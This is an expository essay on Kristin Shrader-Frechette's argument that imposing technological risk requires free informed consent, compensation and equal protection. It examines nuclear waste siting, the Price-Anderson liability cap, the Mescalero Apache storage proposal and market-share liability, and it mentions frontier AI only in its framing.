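# Consent, Compensation and Equal Protection as Conditions for Imposing Technological Risk: Shrader-Frechette's Argument and Frontier AI

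## Risks that people choose and risks imposed on them

Many technologies endanger people who neither make nor use them, such as a family living downwind of a chemical works. In a series of books on nuclear power, toxic waste and pollution, the American philosopher of science Kristin Shrader-Frechette has argued that nobody may impose a serious danger of this kind unless the people exposed give free informed consent, are compensated for what they bear, and receive equal protection. She also argues that anyone who wants to expose some people to more of the danger than others must prove that the inequality is justified. She had reactors and pesticides in mind, but her conditions can be applied equally to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them.

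### The quarrel over irrational fear

The argument grew out of public disputes over risk in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s. In *Risk and Rationality*, Shrader-Frechette (1991) describes Michigan residents who put nails and tacks on their highways to stop the state from burying contaminated cattle, and Illinois townspeople who dug trenches across a landfill's access roads. In New Jersey, citizens took hostage some of the officials who had excluded them from a decision about a hazardous waste facility. Public objections also defeated about half of the attempts to site an oil refinery in the preceding ten years. Nobody had ordered a new commercial reactor since 1974, partly because of public opposition and partly because of rising costs. In one poll, only 10 to 12 percent of Americans said they would willingly live within a mile of a nuclear plant or a hazardous waste facility.

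Industry and many risk experts have attributed this to ignorance or irrationality. The US Department of Energy gave a psychiatrist $85,000 to help counter the public's "irrational fear" of nuclear power. Norman Rasmussen and Christopher Whipple, who each wrote a well-known risk analysis, said that people who drove cars but opposed reactors were inconsistent, because they accepted the larger risk and refused the smaller one. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky likened the fear of pollution to older beliefs about impurity and guilt.

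Shrader-Frechette concedes to these critics that ignorance of science is widespread and regrettable, and that laypeople typically overestimate how severe many technological hazards are. She argues that this doesn't settle the matter, because the experts were answering the wrong question. A driver who opposes a reactor has chosen the risk of driving, while somebody else has chosen the reactor's risk for her. The driver can accept a large risk that she is free to avoid and refuse a smaller one that she isn't, without misjudging the probability of either.

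Societal risk here means a danger that other people's decisions impose. Shrader-Frechette sets aside risks that people choose to run, giving diet drinks and oral contraceptives as examples. The same technology can pose a chosen risk to one person and an imposed risk to another. A motorist chooses the risk of driving, for example, but a pedestrian on the same street does not choose the risk of being hit.

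Shrader-Frechette's best-known statement of the difference is in the eighth chapter of *Risk and Rationality*, where she replies to the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi had illustrated rational choice with someone deciding whether a better job in Chicago is worth the small chance of dying in a plane crash on the way. Shrader-Frechette answers that this person may ask "How safe is rational enough?", and that others may fairly call a fear of flying irrational. But someone deciding about other people's safety has no right to ask that question on their behalf, and must instead ask how safe is "free enough", or "fair enough", or "voluntary enough". People may trade their own safety for a benefit as they see fit, but making the same trade with other people's safety can violate those people's rights even when the total benefit is larger. Her distinction does not depend on scale, since it also applies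 to a parent who gambles with the life of one child. It therefore avoids Harsanyi's earlier reply to a similar objection, that it would be strange if scale were a fundamental variable in moral philosophy.

### Three stages, and who should carry out the last

Experts usually assess a risk in three stages. They first identify a hazard, for instance by asking whether vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical, threatens health. They then estimate how many people it reaches, in what doses, and how many deaths or injuries follow at each dose. Finally, they evaluate the risk by judging what level of exposure, if any, society should accept. Regulators then manage the risk through limits, bans or taxes. According to what Shrader-Frechette calls the standard account, the first two stages are free of values, and better technique can make the third nearly so.

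She thinks this is wrong even about estimation. Health physicists have data on cancer at high doses of radiation and must extrapolate to low doses, where data are lacking. For an exposure of 10 rad, three accepted curves give 560, 4,732 and 10,630 additional cancers per million people, excluding leukaemia and multiple myeloma. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences saw no reason to prefer one model over the others at low doses, so whoever picks a curve makes a judgement that the evidence does not settle. Predictions can also fail. At Maxey Flats in Kentucky, scientists calculated that buried plutonium would take 24,000 years to move half an inch, but ten years after the site opened, investigators found it two miles away.

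Failures like these are a reason to distrust expert numbers, but they do not by themselves justify handing the decision to anybody else, since the neighbours of Maxey Flats had no better model of the groundwater. The separate case for opening up the third stage is that evaluating a risk means comparing it with others, and no measurement settles which comparisons should count most. Risks can be compared by their probability, their benefits, how evenly they fall, or how far the people exposed have agreed to them.

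The usual methods of evaluation make that choice implicitly. Risk-cost-benefit analysis converts every gain and loss into money and adds them up, so the total doesn't show who gains and who loses. The method of "revealed preferences" treats past levels of risk as evidence of what society accepts, though some past victims may have been unwilling. Surveys record what people say they prefer, but some respondents know too little to recognise a serious danger. A fourth method treats the natural level of a hazard as acceptable, even where people could now avoid it. Shrader-Frechette concludes that experts and the public have to negotiate the third stage. Her position, "scientific proceduralism", keeps quantified risk analysis rather than putting the facts to a vote, and holds that evaluations of risk remain open to rational criticism and to correction using the accident record.

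Experts often contrast the "actual" risk, which they calculate, with the "perceived" risk that worries the public. Shrader-Frechette (1990), in *Perceived Risks Versus Actual Risks*, objects that laypeople who call something a high risk often mean more than that it is likely to kill. They also count the lack of consent, or a threat to civil liberties, as part of the danger. That is plausible, and it explains why experts and the public so often misunderstood each other. In *Risk and Rationality*, however, Shrader-Frechette claims that there are no risks except perceived ones, which is hard to accept because a carcinogen that nobody has detected still causes cancers. The rest of her case does not depend on this claim, because she holds that consent and compensation are due however experts define the hazard.

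### Uncertainty

Decision theorists distinguish three states of knowledge. Under certainty, we know what a choice will bring; for example, a country that uses nuclear power will have radioactive waste to manage. In the second state, we know only the probabilities of the outcomes, as in a bet on a fair coin. Under uncertainty, we don't know even the probabilities. Shrader-Frechette places most decisions about technology under uncertainty, because very risky technologies are often new and have no long record of accidents. In her example, estimates of the additional bladder cancer from a lifetime of normal saccharin use differed by a factor of ten million.

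The line between known and unknown probabilities is blurred in practice. Assessors routinely estimate probabilities for new technologies, and Shrader-Frechette quotes many of these estimates herself, including a chance of about one in four that American reactors would suffer a core melt during their lifetime. Her point must be that an estimate with such a wide margin of error is not a known probability. Uncertainty also makes consent harder to obtain, because nobody can inform people of probabilities that nobody knows. She therefore thinks a fair procedure matters more under uncertainty than when the probabilities are known. Under uncertainty she also prefers maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

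### Two borrowed ideas: informed consent and equal protection

Free informed consent comes from medicine. Doctors long assumed that they knew best and that patients should trust them, much like the risk experts. In research on human subjects, this changed in reaction to abuses. The Nuremberg Code, which followed the trial of Nazi doctors after the Second World War, states that "the voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Informed Consent*). Shrader-Frechette also cites the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers observed Black men with syphilis for decades and withheld treatment.

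Consent in this sense usually has four elements, which Shrader-Frechette adopts with little change, according to Katie McShane's review of *Environmental Justice*. Those who impose the risk must disclose all relevant information. The people exposed must be able to understand it and use it in deciding. They must also be free from coercion and competent to decide for themselves. Some of these elements can be present without the others. For example, a prisoner whom researchers promise early release for joining a dangerous experiment may be competent and well informed, but Shrader-Frechette doubts that he can consent freely, because the prison itself is coercive.

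The understanding that consent requires is hard to achieve even in a clinic. Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich note in *Informed Consent* that many studies have found poor understanding among people in clinical trials of key matters, such as the expected risks or the fact that a treatment is experimental. On the standard view, those people did not validly consent. Anyone who applies the medical requirement to a whole population therefore adopts a standard that medicine often fails to meet, even when one researcher is dealing with one volunteer.

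Equal protection is a term of American constitutional law. The Fourteenth Amendment, adopted in 1868, forbids any state to deny a person within its jurisdiction "the equal protection of the laws". The clause binds governments, not private companies, and it does not require the law to treat everyone identically.

Shrader-Frechette uses equal protection as a moral principle as well as a legal one, and criticizes risk standards based on averages. Regulators often treat a hazard as negligible if it adds less than one in a million to the average person's yearly chance of death. But the same exposure can be worse for children, the elderly, or people who have already absorbed other carcinogens. She points out that a child's right to schooling depends on that child's aptitudes and needs, and asks why protection from risk should depend on an average person's. Equal protection in her sense can therefore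 require unequal treatment. She argues that a society that approves higher risks for some people owes them, at a minimum, compensation.

Her equality principle holds prima facie, meaning that it holds unless someone shows a good enough reason against it. The duty to keep a promise is similar. Someone may miss a promised lunch to help an injured person by the road, but they need a good reason for breaking the promise. The equality principle likewise allows unequal risks, but whoever wants to impose them must justify the inequality.

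### From reactors to environmental justice

Shrader-Frechette took a degree in mathematics, also studied physics, and wrote a doctorate in the philosophy of science at the University of Notre Dame (1972). Her *Biographical Sketch* (2025) lists later research posts in economics, hydrogeology and biology, service on the science advisory board of the US Environmental Protection Agency, and a chair at Notre Dame from 1998 until she became emerita in 2019. Her first book on nuclear power appeared in 1980. She opposes the technology, and the subtitle of her 2011 book recommends "Renewable Energy, Not Nuclear Power".

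*Risk and Rationality* contains the general theory. Two years later, in *Burying Uncertainty*, Shrader-Frechette (1993) applied it to Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the proposed site of the first permanent American repository for high-level commercial nuclear waste. The Department of Energy, which wanted the repository, and the state of Nevada, which fought it, both supported some of the work. Her ethical objections were that the law capped liability for accidents, that future generations could not consent, and that the plan let some people bear more of the risk for the sake of the total benefit. She thought these problems could be solved in principle, but probably at prohibitive cost. She proposed storing the waste for about a century in monitored facilities, on terms negotiated with the host communities, and keeping it retrievable by later generations. The case extends the idea of consent to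 people distant in time, since some of those at risk would not be born for thousands of years.

In *Environmental Justice* (2002), Shrader-Frechette shifted her focus from the danger itself to the people who bear it, who are often poor or belong to minorities. She named the principle of prima facie political equality, under which equal treatment needs no defence and those who want unequal treatment must justify it. The principle covers both the distribution of burdens and a say in the decisions, and it would give citizens the rights to consent, due process and compensation that medical patients have. McShane objects, with some reason, that the book never states the principle clearly. She adds that this matters little in the actual cases, where the wrong is nearly always a failure to obtain consent or to compensate. In a later article, *Human Rights and Duties to Alleviate Environmental Injustice*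 (2007), Shrader-Frechette argued that ordinary citizens also bear responsibility if they benefit from institutions that help to cause such injustice, and that they must either stop taking part in those institutions or help to reform them.

Across these books the argument comes down to three requirements:

- **Consent:** nobody may impose a serious societal risk on people who have not given their free informed consent to it.
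- **Compensation:** those who impose the risk must compensate the people who bear it, and must accept full liability, without a statutory cap, for the damage if an accident happens.
- **Equal protection:** everyone has the same claim to protection from the risk, and whoever wants to expose some people more than others carries the burden of proving that the difference is justified.

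## Why imposed risk requires consent and compensation

The case for consent and compensation in *Risk and Rationality* runs mainly through two chapters. In the ninth, Shrader-Frechette argues that when nobody knows whether a technology is safe, society should protect the public before it protects industry. In the twelfth, she proposes the legal and political changes that this would need. She doesn't number her premises, but the argument is roughly this:

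1. People have a right to bodily security, and a serious societal risk threatens it.
2. Nobody may use some people merely as a means to other people's ends, so a gain to industry or to the wider economy does not justify the threat.
3. Anyone whose action will do a compensable harm to another person must buy the right to do it from that person.
4. No payment can make good some harms, of which death is the clearest.
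5. Only the people exposed to a risk have the authority to consent to it.
6. Therefore, whoever imposes a serious risk owes compensation to the people exposed, and nobody may impose a significant risk of an incompensable harm without their free informed consent.

Shrader-Frechette's argument depends on the ban on using people merely as means. Without it, a defender of nuclear power could accept her other premises about harm and reply that a death is a very great harm, but one that a large enough benefit can outweigh. She supports the ban partly by analogy. People once said that abolishing slavery would destroy the South's economy, and she thinks those who oppose strict safety rules on economic grounds are arguing in the same way. The analogy shows that an economic loss does not automatically defeat a moral claim. But slavery certainly and totally injured the people enslaved, whereas most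 people who live near a reactor will never be harmed by it, so her critics can condemn slavery and still doubt that imposing a small risk wrongs anyone.

The term "incompensable harm" comes from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who means a harm so serious that no amount of money could compensate the victim. Someone who negligently kills another person cannot compensate them afterwards, however fair and efficient the courts are. Thomson is writing about people who have caused such a harm, but Shrader-Frechette extends the point to people who only risk causing one. She holds that imposing a significant risk of death without consent is itself an incompensable harm. This seems too strong. Some people accept higher wages for dangerous work, so money can compensate them for running a small risk of death, even though it can't compensate them for dying. Shrader-Frechette also doesn't say how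 large a risk must be to count as significant, although she admits that borderline cases are difficult.

A better argument for Shrader-Frechette's conclusion starts from the difference between paying someone before an accident and paying her after it. If a factory pollutes a woman's well, its owner can pay for a new one, and she ends up roughly where she started. If an explosion at the factory kills her, the owner can't compensate her afterward. A payment can only be worth something to her if she receives it beforehand for running the risk, and only she can say whether it is enough. She may decide that no amount would be. Consent is therefore indispensable where the harm is death, because she and the owner can only reach an agreement before the accident.

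### What the medical comparison demands

A doctor may expose patients to a risk that isn't part of their treatment only after they, or people who represent them, have given free informed consent. The doctor has to explain the danger, but she may not decide for the patients, even if she knows more about the risk and they misjudge it. In *How Some Risk Frameworks Disenfranchise the Public*, Shrader-Frechette (1997) applies the same rule to a company that wants to build a hazardous facility: "Those who bear the burdens have the right to accept or reject the load." The company's engineers may know far more than the neighbours about the chance of an accident, but in her view they may not make the decision for the neighbours, even if the neighbours get the odds wrong.

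Her examples show that the conditions for consent often fail outside the clinic. After a fire in a state office building in Binghamton, New York, about 180 gallons of coolant containing PCBs, a family of toxic industrial chemicals, spread through the building. Officials reopened the contaminated garage because downtown Binghamton was short of parking, and the state's director of health concealed information to calm the public. Drivers chose to use the garage, but they couldn't have given informed consent.

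In Britain, a government committee judged the weedkiller 2,4,5-T safe if workers used it properly. The farmworkers' union replied that a low-paid labourer often cannot refuse to spray in the wrong weather or with defective protective equipment. Such a worker could know the instructions and still not be free to follow them.

Shrader-Frechette finds a general dilemma in such cases. The people best able to give free informed consent to a dangerous job are well educated and have other ways to earn a living, so they are the least likely to take it. The people who do take it tend to be poorly educated or short of money. She describes coal miners in Appalachia, where absentee corporations controlled 80 percent of the land and mineral rights, as well as the only jobs. Even miners with generous pay and perfect information had to choose between a dangerous job, no job and leaving home. She concludes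 that society must either give up the traditional doctrine of consent or pay extra to people who would otherwise be unlikely to agree. Extra pay is fairer to the miners than underpaying them, but it doesn't make their consent any freer, because larger offers are harder to refuse, especially for desperate people.

The comparison with medicine also fails in one respect. Researchers can run a drug trial without the people who decline to join, but a company can't build a reactor without exposing every household beside it to the risk. This leads to the objection that requiring consent gives every resident a veto. Shrader-Frechette's practical proposals rely on negotiation with whole communities.

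### How a community could consent

American agencies and companies commonly chose sites for hazardous facilities by a method nicknamed DAD, for "decide, announce, defend", and the real decision was often made before residents spoke at a hearing. Residents could intervene at licensing hearings, but intervenor status was hard to obtain and did not guarantee adequate funds. At hearings on nuclear plants, they could ask whether a plant would meet the radiation standards, but not whether the standards were good enough.

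Shrader-Frechette would replace this with bargaining between the developer and the people exposed, under three conditions. First, the parties should have roughly equal political and economic power. Residents rarely have a company's resources, so taxpayers should fund their experts, lawyers and staff. Second, the government should pay for several rival risk assessments that use different methods and assumptions about values. Third, a group of citizens and experts with no conflict of interest should run the process, because interested parties can too easily capture a regulatory agency with wide discretion.

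These conditions address defects in the usual procedure. For example, residents who have only the developer's assessment can learn what its experts think, but not which conclusions depend on a disputed assumption. Rival assessments help reveal those assumptions and make it harder for either side to present a choice between values as a scientific finding.

A dispute over a planned power facility on the Hudson River shows that people who disagree about the size of a danger can still agree on terms for limiting it. In the dispute, which began in 1964, the US Environmental Protection Agency opposed five New York utilities over the facility's effects on striped bass. Biologists spent more than a decade and tens of millions of dollars on the question without reaching definite conclusions about the long-term effects. The parties settled only when they stopped trying to define and explain every effect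 and negotiated a schedule for shutting down generating units at times when this would spare fish. The case is much weaker as evidence about consent, since the negotiators were a federal agency and five companies.

On agreements with residents, Shrader-Frechette relies on Elizabeth Peelle, an environmental sociologist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Peelle studied three plans for limiting the local effects of two nuclear plants, in Tennessee and Washington State, and a coal-burning plant in Wyoming. Each plan cost its utility between $125,000 and $900,000 a year. The Wyoming plan, the most comprehensive, guaranteed the community money for mental health and social services, recreation, roads and law enforcement. The Tennessee and Wyoming utilities offered compensation for undesirable effects such as an unfair distribution of risk, while the Washington utility offered financial incentives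 to accept the plant. All three plans included some monitoring of hazards.

The utilities began these talks under pressure from a county that refused to rezone a site and from environmental and farming groups that contested a licence. Residents could bargain because these allies could delay the projects. A community without such allies would probably have received less.

Peelle's cases show that negotiation can produce workable agreements at a modest cost, but they are weaker evidence that those agreements amounted to consent. Peelle and Shrader-Frechette both count participation as successful if it leads to a decision that the informed, affected public accepts, a standard that doesn't measure how many residents privately objected. Some of the money was prepaid taxes. Prepayment helps a county that must build roads before a plant opens, but the utility would have owed those taxes anyway,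 so they are a poor example of compensation for risk.

According to sociologists whom Shrader-Frechette cites, most people who negotiate over local risks care as much about independent monitoring, rights to information and access to decisions as about financial incentives. Payments gain public support only if the deal also guarantees that the facility will meet local health and safety criteria, gives residents some control, and treats negotiation as a legitimate way to settle the dispute. She attributes the success of New Jersey's hazardous waste siting commission to its efforts to reduce, recycle and detoxify the waste as well as to pay for it.

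### When negotiation fails

Companies that expect to win in court and residents who expect to win by delay both have little reason to bargain. Shrader-Frechette quotes a legal expert who predicts that parties with high stakes and incompatible goals will manipulate negotiations and then sue anyway. She accepts that negotiation will sometimes fail for this reason and proposes adversary assessment as the fallback.

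This is a structured public argument in which scientists present competing technical positions, and social scientists and humanities scholars argue for competing judgements about what is acceptable. Laypeople also take part. As in negotiation, public money pays for the citizens' side, and people without a stake control the process. Some democratic body, probably a representative one, makes the final decision rather than the experts. Her precedent is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council had a citizen board review the federal safety procedures for recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different sources. The council unanimously approved the board's recommendations.

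A contest between experts may not settle much. Daniel Fiorino, in *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* (1989), describes Dorothy Nelkin's studies of two disputes, over a nuclear plant in upstate New York and a new runway at Boston's airport. Expert advice clarified the technical choices but tended to increase conflict, and people trusted the experts who took their side. Fiorino, then an adviser at the Environmental Protection Agency, also thinks that the participation movement of the 1960s and 1970s reinforced an American habit of confrontation and replaced discussion with lawsuits. He reports a more promising suggestion from Harvey Brooks, to use lay juries or citizens' commissions for selected disputes. Their members would have time to study the issue and question the experts, away from lobbyists and the press. Shrader-Frechette's version, which she elsewhere calls a "public jury",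 could share these advantages if its members listened to the rival experts instead of simply picking a side.

Even a fair jury cannot give the consent that Shrader-Frechette's argument requires. If only the people exposed to a risk have the authority to consent to it, jurors chosen because they have no stake can't consent for them. A city council can't either, unless its powers to represent them extend that far. Adversary assessment is valuable because it gives the people at risk a fair hearing, but a developer who wins has permission from the public authorities and may still lack the neighbours' consent.

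### Bribery, vaccination and cost

Many residents dislike trading safety for money. They say developers will use negotiation to bribe poor towns, or that some towns will use it to extort payments. Shrader-Frechette answers that negotiation has the same flaws as democracy, because people who are free to choose sometimes choose badly, and the only sure way to prevent this is to never let them choose. If people in Oregon vote for a dangerous copper smelter because they need the jobs, she blames the society that left them so desperate. She quotes Thomson's remark that nobody in a moderately well-off society should have to choose between starving and risking a harm that cannot be compensated.

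This is a good reply to anyone who would rather give the town no say, yet it is a weaker defence of the town's consent. Shrader-Frechette requires bargaining parties to be roughly equal in power, but she concedes that where power in society is unequal, negotiation will reflect the inequality and cannot correct it. By her own test, the desperate town has not freely consented, whoever is to blame for its desperation. She has shown only that a negotiated siting is better than an imposed one, and she describes her claim as modest in this way.

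Minimum safety standards limit the damage that an unequal bargain can do. Shrader-Frechette holds that uniform standards must be in place before the talks begin, and that no community may accept weaker ones in return for money. Bargaining can only add to the minimum, with benefits such as compensation, local control or a further reduction in risk. This rule prevents the worst outcome, in which the poorest towns sell their protection most cheaply. Although she insists that the people at risk have a right to be wrong, the rule allows them to make a bad bargain only if it keeps the minimum standards. The protection this gives depends on how good the standards are, and she herself faults those based on averages.

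Another objection is that a universal requirement of consent would make public vaccination impossible. Shrader-Frechette replies that people presumably have no right to refuse vaccination if refusing would put others at risk. Other people's right to bodily security, not the government's convenience, limits the right to consent. For the same reason, society may take a firearm from someone who is likely to misuse it.

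This reply works well for contagious diseases, since an unvaccinated person can infect somebody who never agreed to be exposed. It doesn't cover a vaccine that protects only the person who receives it. The reply could also help her opponents. If a town refuses a store for nuclear waste, the waste stays near other people, and the government might claim that the refusal endangers them. She would need to say that a person who spreads an infection is a source of danger, whereas a town that declines to take someone else's waste is not. That distinction seems right for a town that had no part in producing the waste, but it is less convincing for one that has long used nuclear electricity. Shrader-Frechette acknowledges at the start of the twelfth chapter that people sometimes avoid their fair share of a burden that serves an essential public purpose, but she doesn't explain in her answer to the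 vaccination objection how to identify those cases.

Others object that nobody could compensate everyone for every technological risk. Shrader-Frechette answers that rights don't lapse when they are inconvenient, and that no one would tell a victim of racial discrimination that compensation was impractical. She allows an exception where compensation is nearly impossible. She adds that society can begin with the worst risks, and that courts and city councils have already shown that compensation can work.

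Starting with the worst risks is sensible, and it fits an argument that concerns only serious dangers. The comparison with discrimination is less helpful, because a court can usually identify the victim and what she lost. Air pollution may expose millions to a slight danger, and most will never know whether it harmed them. Peelle's agreements don't solve this problem either, because each involved a known utility, a particular site and a community that could negotiate. For hazards spread across a whole country, compensation would have to come mostly through taxes, insurance and the courts.

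### A nuclear waste store on Mescalero land

In the 1990s, leaders of the Mescalero Apache in New Mexico proposed to host a store for spent nuclear fuel on the tribe's reservation. The store would be "monitored" and "retrievable", meaning that people would watch over the fuel and could remove it later. Sachs, in *The Mescalero Apache Indians and Monitored Retrievable Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel*, says the proposal raised difficult questions about sovereignty, environmental justice and democratic consent. Shrader-Frechette (1996) took up the same case in *Environmental Justice and Native Americans*. The case is an unusually hard test of her theory because the community's own government offered to take the waste.

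Her account of Appalachia gives one reason to doubt that a community can freely accept such an offer. If a reservation has few jobs or other sources of income, its members may accept the waste as the only way to pay for things that richer communities take for granted. The tribe's votes give another reason. Members rejected the store in January 1995, but supporters petitioned for a second vote, and the proposal passed that March. A community may properly change its mind, but free consent depends on being able to refuse, and refusal carries less weight than acceptance if a "no" can lead to another vote within weeks while a "yes" leads to a contract. The plan later collapsed when talks with the utilities failed.

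Outsiders who call the tribe's decision unfree and overrule it for the tribe's own good treat its members much as the risk experts treated the public. *How Tribal Principles of Environmental Justice Guide Tribal Government Decisions* argues that elected tribal leaders and tribal members are the proper judges of how environmental racism affects them. It also objects to the common picture of tribes as vulnerable, disorganized communities that outside interests exploit. Shrader-Frechette has reason to take this objection seriously, since she cites John Stuart Mill against paternalism and insists that people at risk should be allowed to make their own mistakes.

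The tribe can have the right to decide even if poverty narrows its choices, and the utilities can still be at fault for taking advantage of that poverty. On Shrader-Frechette's principles, whoever wants to move the waste has the main duty to improve the conditions of the choice. The tribe would need independent experts at public expense, a storage site that met the same safety standards as any other, and a way to refuse without losing money that its schools or clinics depended on. Without these, the tribe's agreement would be a weak justification for the utilities, but that alone wouldn't entitle an outsider to forbid it. Her theory covers what the utilities owe the tribe before it decides, but offers less guidance on what should happen when a legitimate government accepts a poor bargain.

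In June 1995, protesters in Ruidoso, a town next to the reservation, rallied against the store. An accident could have affected people there, but they had no vote in a tribal election. If consent must come from everyone exposed, the tribe's agreement could cover its own members at most. A government's borders seldom match the area an accident could reach, so a negotiator must first decide whose consent is needed.

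### The liability cap for nuclear power

Shrader-Frechette's main example of a law that denies accident victims full compensation is the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the liability of American nuclear operators. The main text of *Risk and Rationality* gives an old limit of $640 million, but a correction page raises it to $7.2 billion, following amendments in 1988. The same page gives a Soviet economist's estimate that the 1986 Chernobyl accident would cost between $283 billion and $358 billion in clean-up and economic loss.

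The cap would therefore cover 2 to 2.5 percent of losses on that scale. If victims shared the money in proportion to their losses, a family whose $100,000 house had become uninhabitable would receive about $2,000 to $2,500. Shrader-Frechette uses these figures to show that someone could reasonably keep asking for more protection. Even a cap ten times as high, at $72 billion, would cover at most about a quarter of the losses. The cap has since risen to roughly $16 billion, which is less than 6 percent of the lower loss estimate, even without adjusting that estimate for inflation since 1990.

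She thinks the cap also undermines what the industry tells the public. If a catastrophe is as unlikely as the industry claims, full coverage should not be dangerous to provide, so people reasonably suspect that the chance is higher. This persuasively explains why the public distrusts the industry, but it doesn't show that accidents are likely. A company may be unable to bear a very large loss even if the chance of it is tiny, and insurers may refuse to cover a danger because they can't estimate it. The fairness objection doesn't depend on anyone's motives, because unless the government chooses to pay, losses above the cap fall on people who never agreed to bear them.

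One objection is that full liability would prevent useful inventions. The nuclear industry's main lobby admitted that no major American company would have generated nuclear power without the liability cap, and Shrader-Frechette takes this as evidence that nuclear power could not survive in an open market. For technologies essential to the public good, she suggests that taxpayers provide the insurance or that investors form insurance pools. Public insurance would protect victims better than a cap does, but it would shift the cost of an accident from the operator to the public. That would weaken the operator's incentive to be careful, and this incentive is one of her main reasons for wanting full liability.

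Shrader-Frechette says that if nobody will insure a technology, developers could still test it where the people at risk give informed consent and sign releases, as volunteers do in medical experiments. People who sign a release give up some or all of their right to sue, so she must think that consent can sometimes replace compensation after an accident. The quality of the consent then matters even more, because a poor town that signed such a release would lose its protection both before and after an accident.

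### Proving who caused the harm

Removing the cap does not help a victim who can't prove her case. Someone with cancer may not know which substance caused it or which company released the substance. The disease can take thirty years to appear. Lawsuits are slow and expensive, and the company usually knows more than the patient. In Colorado, fewer than two people a year typically received workers' compensation for occupational cancer, although epidemiologists estimated that many times that number deserved it. Shrader-Frechette concludes that companies avoid paying for much of the harm they do because suing costs victims too much.

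The California Supreme Court's decision in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* suggests a remedy. The plaintiff was a young woman injured by diethylstilbestrol, or DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. She could not tell which company had made the pills. Two or three hundred companies had produced the drug, though six or seven of them held 90 percent of the market. The ordinary rule required her to identify the maker, so she would have recovered nothing. The court instead held each defendant liable in proportion to its market share, unless it could show that its product had not caused the injury. A company with 30 percent of the market would pay 30 percent of the damages.

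In a single case, this means that companies pay for an injury they probably didn't cause. Across many cases, each company pays for roughly the harm it did, because a company that sold 30 percent of the pills will have caused about 30 percent of the injuries. Shrader-Frechette reads the decision as a precedent for dividing liability according to the risk each company created, when no one can prove which of them did the harm. The precedent is too narrow to support her wider proposals. The court knew that DES was the cause, and only the maker was unknown. A patient who has breathed the smoke of several factories often doesn't know which chemical made her ill, or whether any of them did, and she can't work it out from market shares.

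For such cases, she suggests that courts could follow a model law by the lawyer Jeffrey Trauberman and presume that a substance caused a disease once the patient has shown a specified level and length of exposure. American law already used a similar presumption for coal miners with black lung disease. She also suggests that hazardous industries pay into a compensation fund, partly through taxes that rise with the danger of what they make or release. A patient could claim from the fund or sue the company directly. A fund would reach more victims than lawsuits do, and companies that paid more for greater hazards would still have a reason to reduce them.

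Shrader-Frechette is inconsistent about the rule of liability. She describes a New Jersey strict liability law, which lets people recover damages from hazardous waste facilities without proving negligence, and says that she will argue for "full, but not strict, liability". Within two pages she proposes that companies be liable "without fault" for all the damage they cause, and she then defends this proposal against the charge that it would hold back invention. Liability without fault is ordinarily another name for strict liability, so the two passages are hard to reconcile. Her reasoning supports liability without fault, because victims who struggle to prove what made them ill will find it even harder to prove that a company was careless.

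Shrader-Frechette also wavers on liability caps. She wants to abolish all limits on liability that protect risky technologies at the public's expense, but she suggests reducing a company's total liability if it warns potential victims promptly. Such warnings would help people give informed consent. But reduced liability is still a limit, and people who couldn't act on a warning would be no safer and would receive less compensation. By her own argument, the reduction would be acceptable only if people were free to refuse the risk after reading the warning.

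### Consent by people who are not yet born

Nuclear waste will endanger future people who can neither take part in a negotiation nor sue the companies that produced it. In medicine, a representative may consent for a patient who is unable to, but it's hard to find a suitable representative for people thousands of years away. Everyone who uses nuclear electricity today gains by leaving the waste to later generations. A court would hesitate to let a guardian consent to an experiment on her ward if she stood to profit from it, and the present generation is in much the same position.

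Shrader-Frechette holds that people of every generation have equal basic rights, so she can't treat future people's absence as consent. In *Burying Uncertainty*, she proposes keeping nuclear waste in retrievable storage for a century, which would let the people who inherit the danger respond to it with their own knowledge and values. They might move the waste, treat it by a method that doesn't exist yet, or decide to bury it after all.

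Retrievable storage improves the position of later generations without obtaining their consent. They can decide what to do with the waste, which permanent burial would prevent, but they must also pay to guard it and bear a risk of accidents or neglect that they never accepted. Which plan treats them better depends partly on whether institutions are more likely to remain competent for a hundred years than rock is to hold the waste for far longer. Since the waste already exists, every available plan leaves some risk to people who cannot agree to it. Shrader-Frechette's principle can still rule out reasons of mere convenience, such as burying the waste beyond reach because present taxpayers would rather not pay to monitor it.

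## Equal protection and the burden of proof

Consent and compensation would matter even if everyone faced the same danger from a technology. But some people usually face more danger than others, and Shrader-Frechette's third requirement, equal protection, concerns who must justify that difference.

The history of ethylene dibromide, a fungicide, shows why it matters who bears the burden of proof. American assessors established in 1973 that it was carcinogenic, but gathering the epidemiological data and completing the regulatory procedure took more than a decade. Meanwhile, the chemical turned up in bread, flour and cereals, in quantities that assessors thought could cause up to 200,000 cancers a year. When the Environmental Protection Agency announced limits, manufacturers switched to methyl bromide, a close chemical relative that no rule covered. According to Shrader-Frechette, officials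 expected to need another decade to regulate it. Because the government had to build a separate case against each chemical, consumers were exposed during the delay. If manufacturers had needed to prove methyl bromide safe before using it, they would have borne the financial cost of the delay instead.

### From equality to the burden of proof

The phrase "prima facie political equality" appears in *Risk and Rationality*. In a passage McShane quotes from the later *Environmental Justice*, Shrader-Frechette writes that the principle "presumes that equality is defensible and that only different or unequal treatment requires justification".

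For Shrader-Frechette, equal treatment means treating people in proportion to the strength of their claims. Those claims can depend on merit, special needs, compensation due for a past wrong, or society's interest in rewarding certain kinds of action. In one of her examples, a man builds a pesticide plant in Houston and the emissions damage his neighbour's health. A regulator who gave the two men's interests the same weight would treat them identically but not equally, because the owner has no claim to profit at the expense of his neighbour's health.

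She gives four reasons for starting from equality: all humans have the same capacity for a happy life; free, informed and rational people would probably agree to equal rights; ideas such as justice and autonomy presuppose equality; and the idea of law presupposes it too. Few of her opponents would reject all four. A utilitarian, who judges actions by the total welfare they produce, also counts everyone's welfare equally, but may think morality requires no further equality. He could then let a few people bear a high risk if this increased total welfare.

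Shrader-Frechette borrows from the American moral philosopher William Frankena the condition that unequal treatment is justified only if it works to the advantage of everyone, including the people treated worse. She argues that any weaker condition would allow society to use those people as means to other people's ends. If an inequality needs a special justification, whoever wants the inequality bears the burden of proof, and if they fail to meet it, the presumption of equality stands. A company that wants to expose a town to extra danger must therefore show that the town itself will gain, even if the town hasn't shown that it will be worse off.

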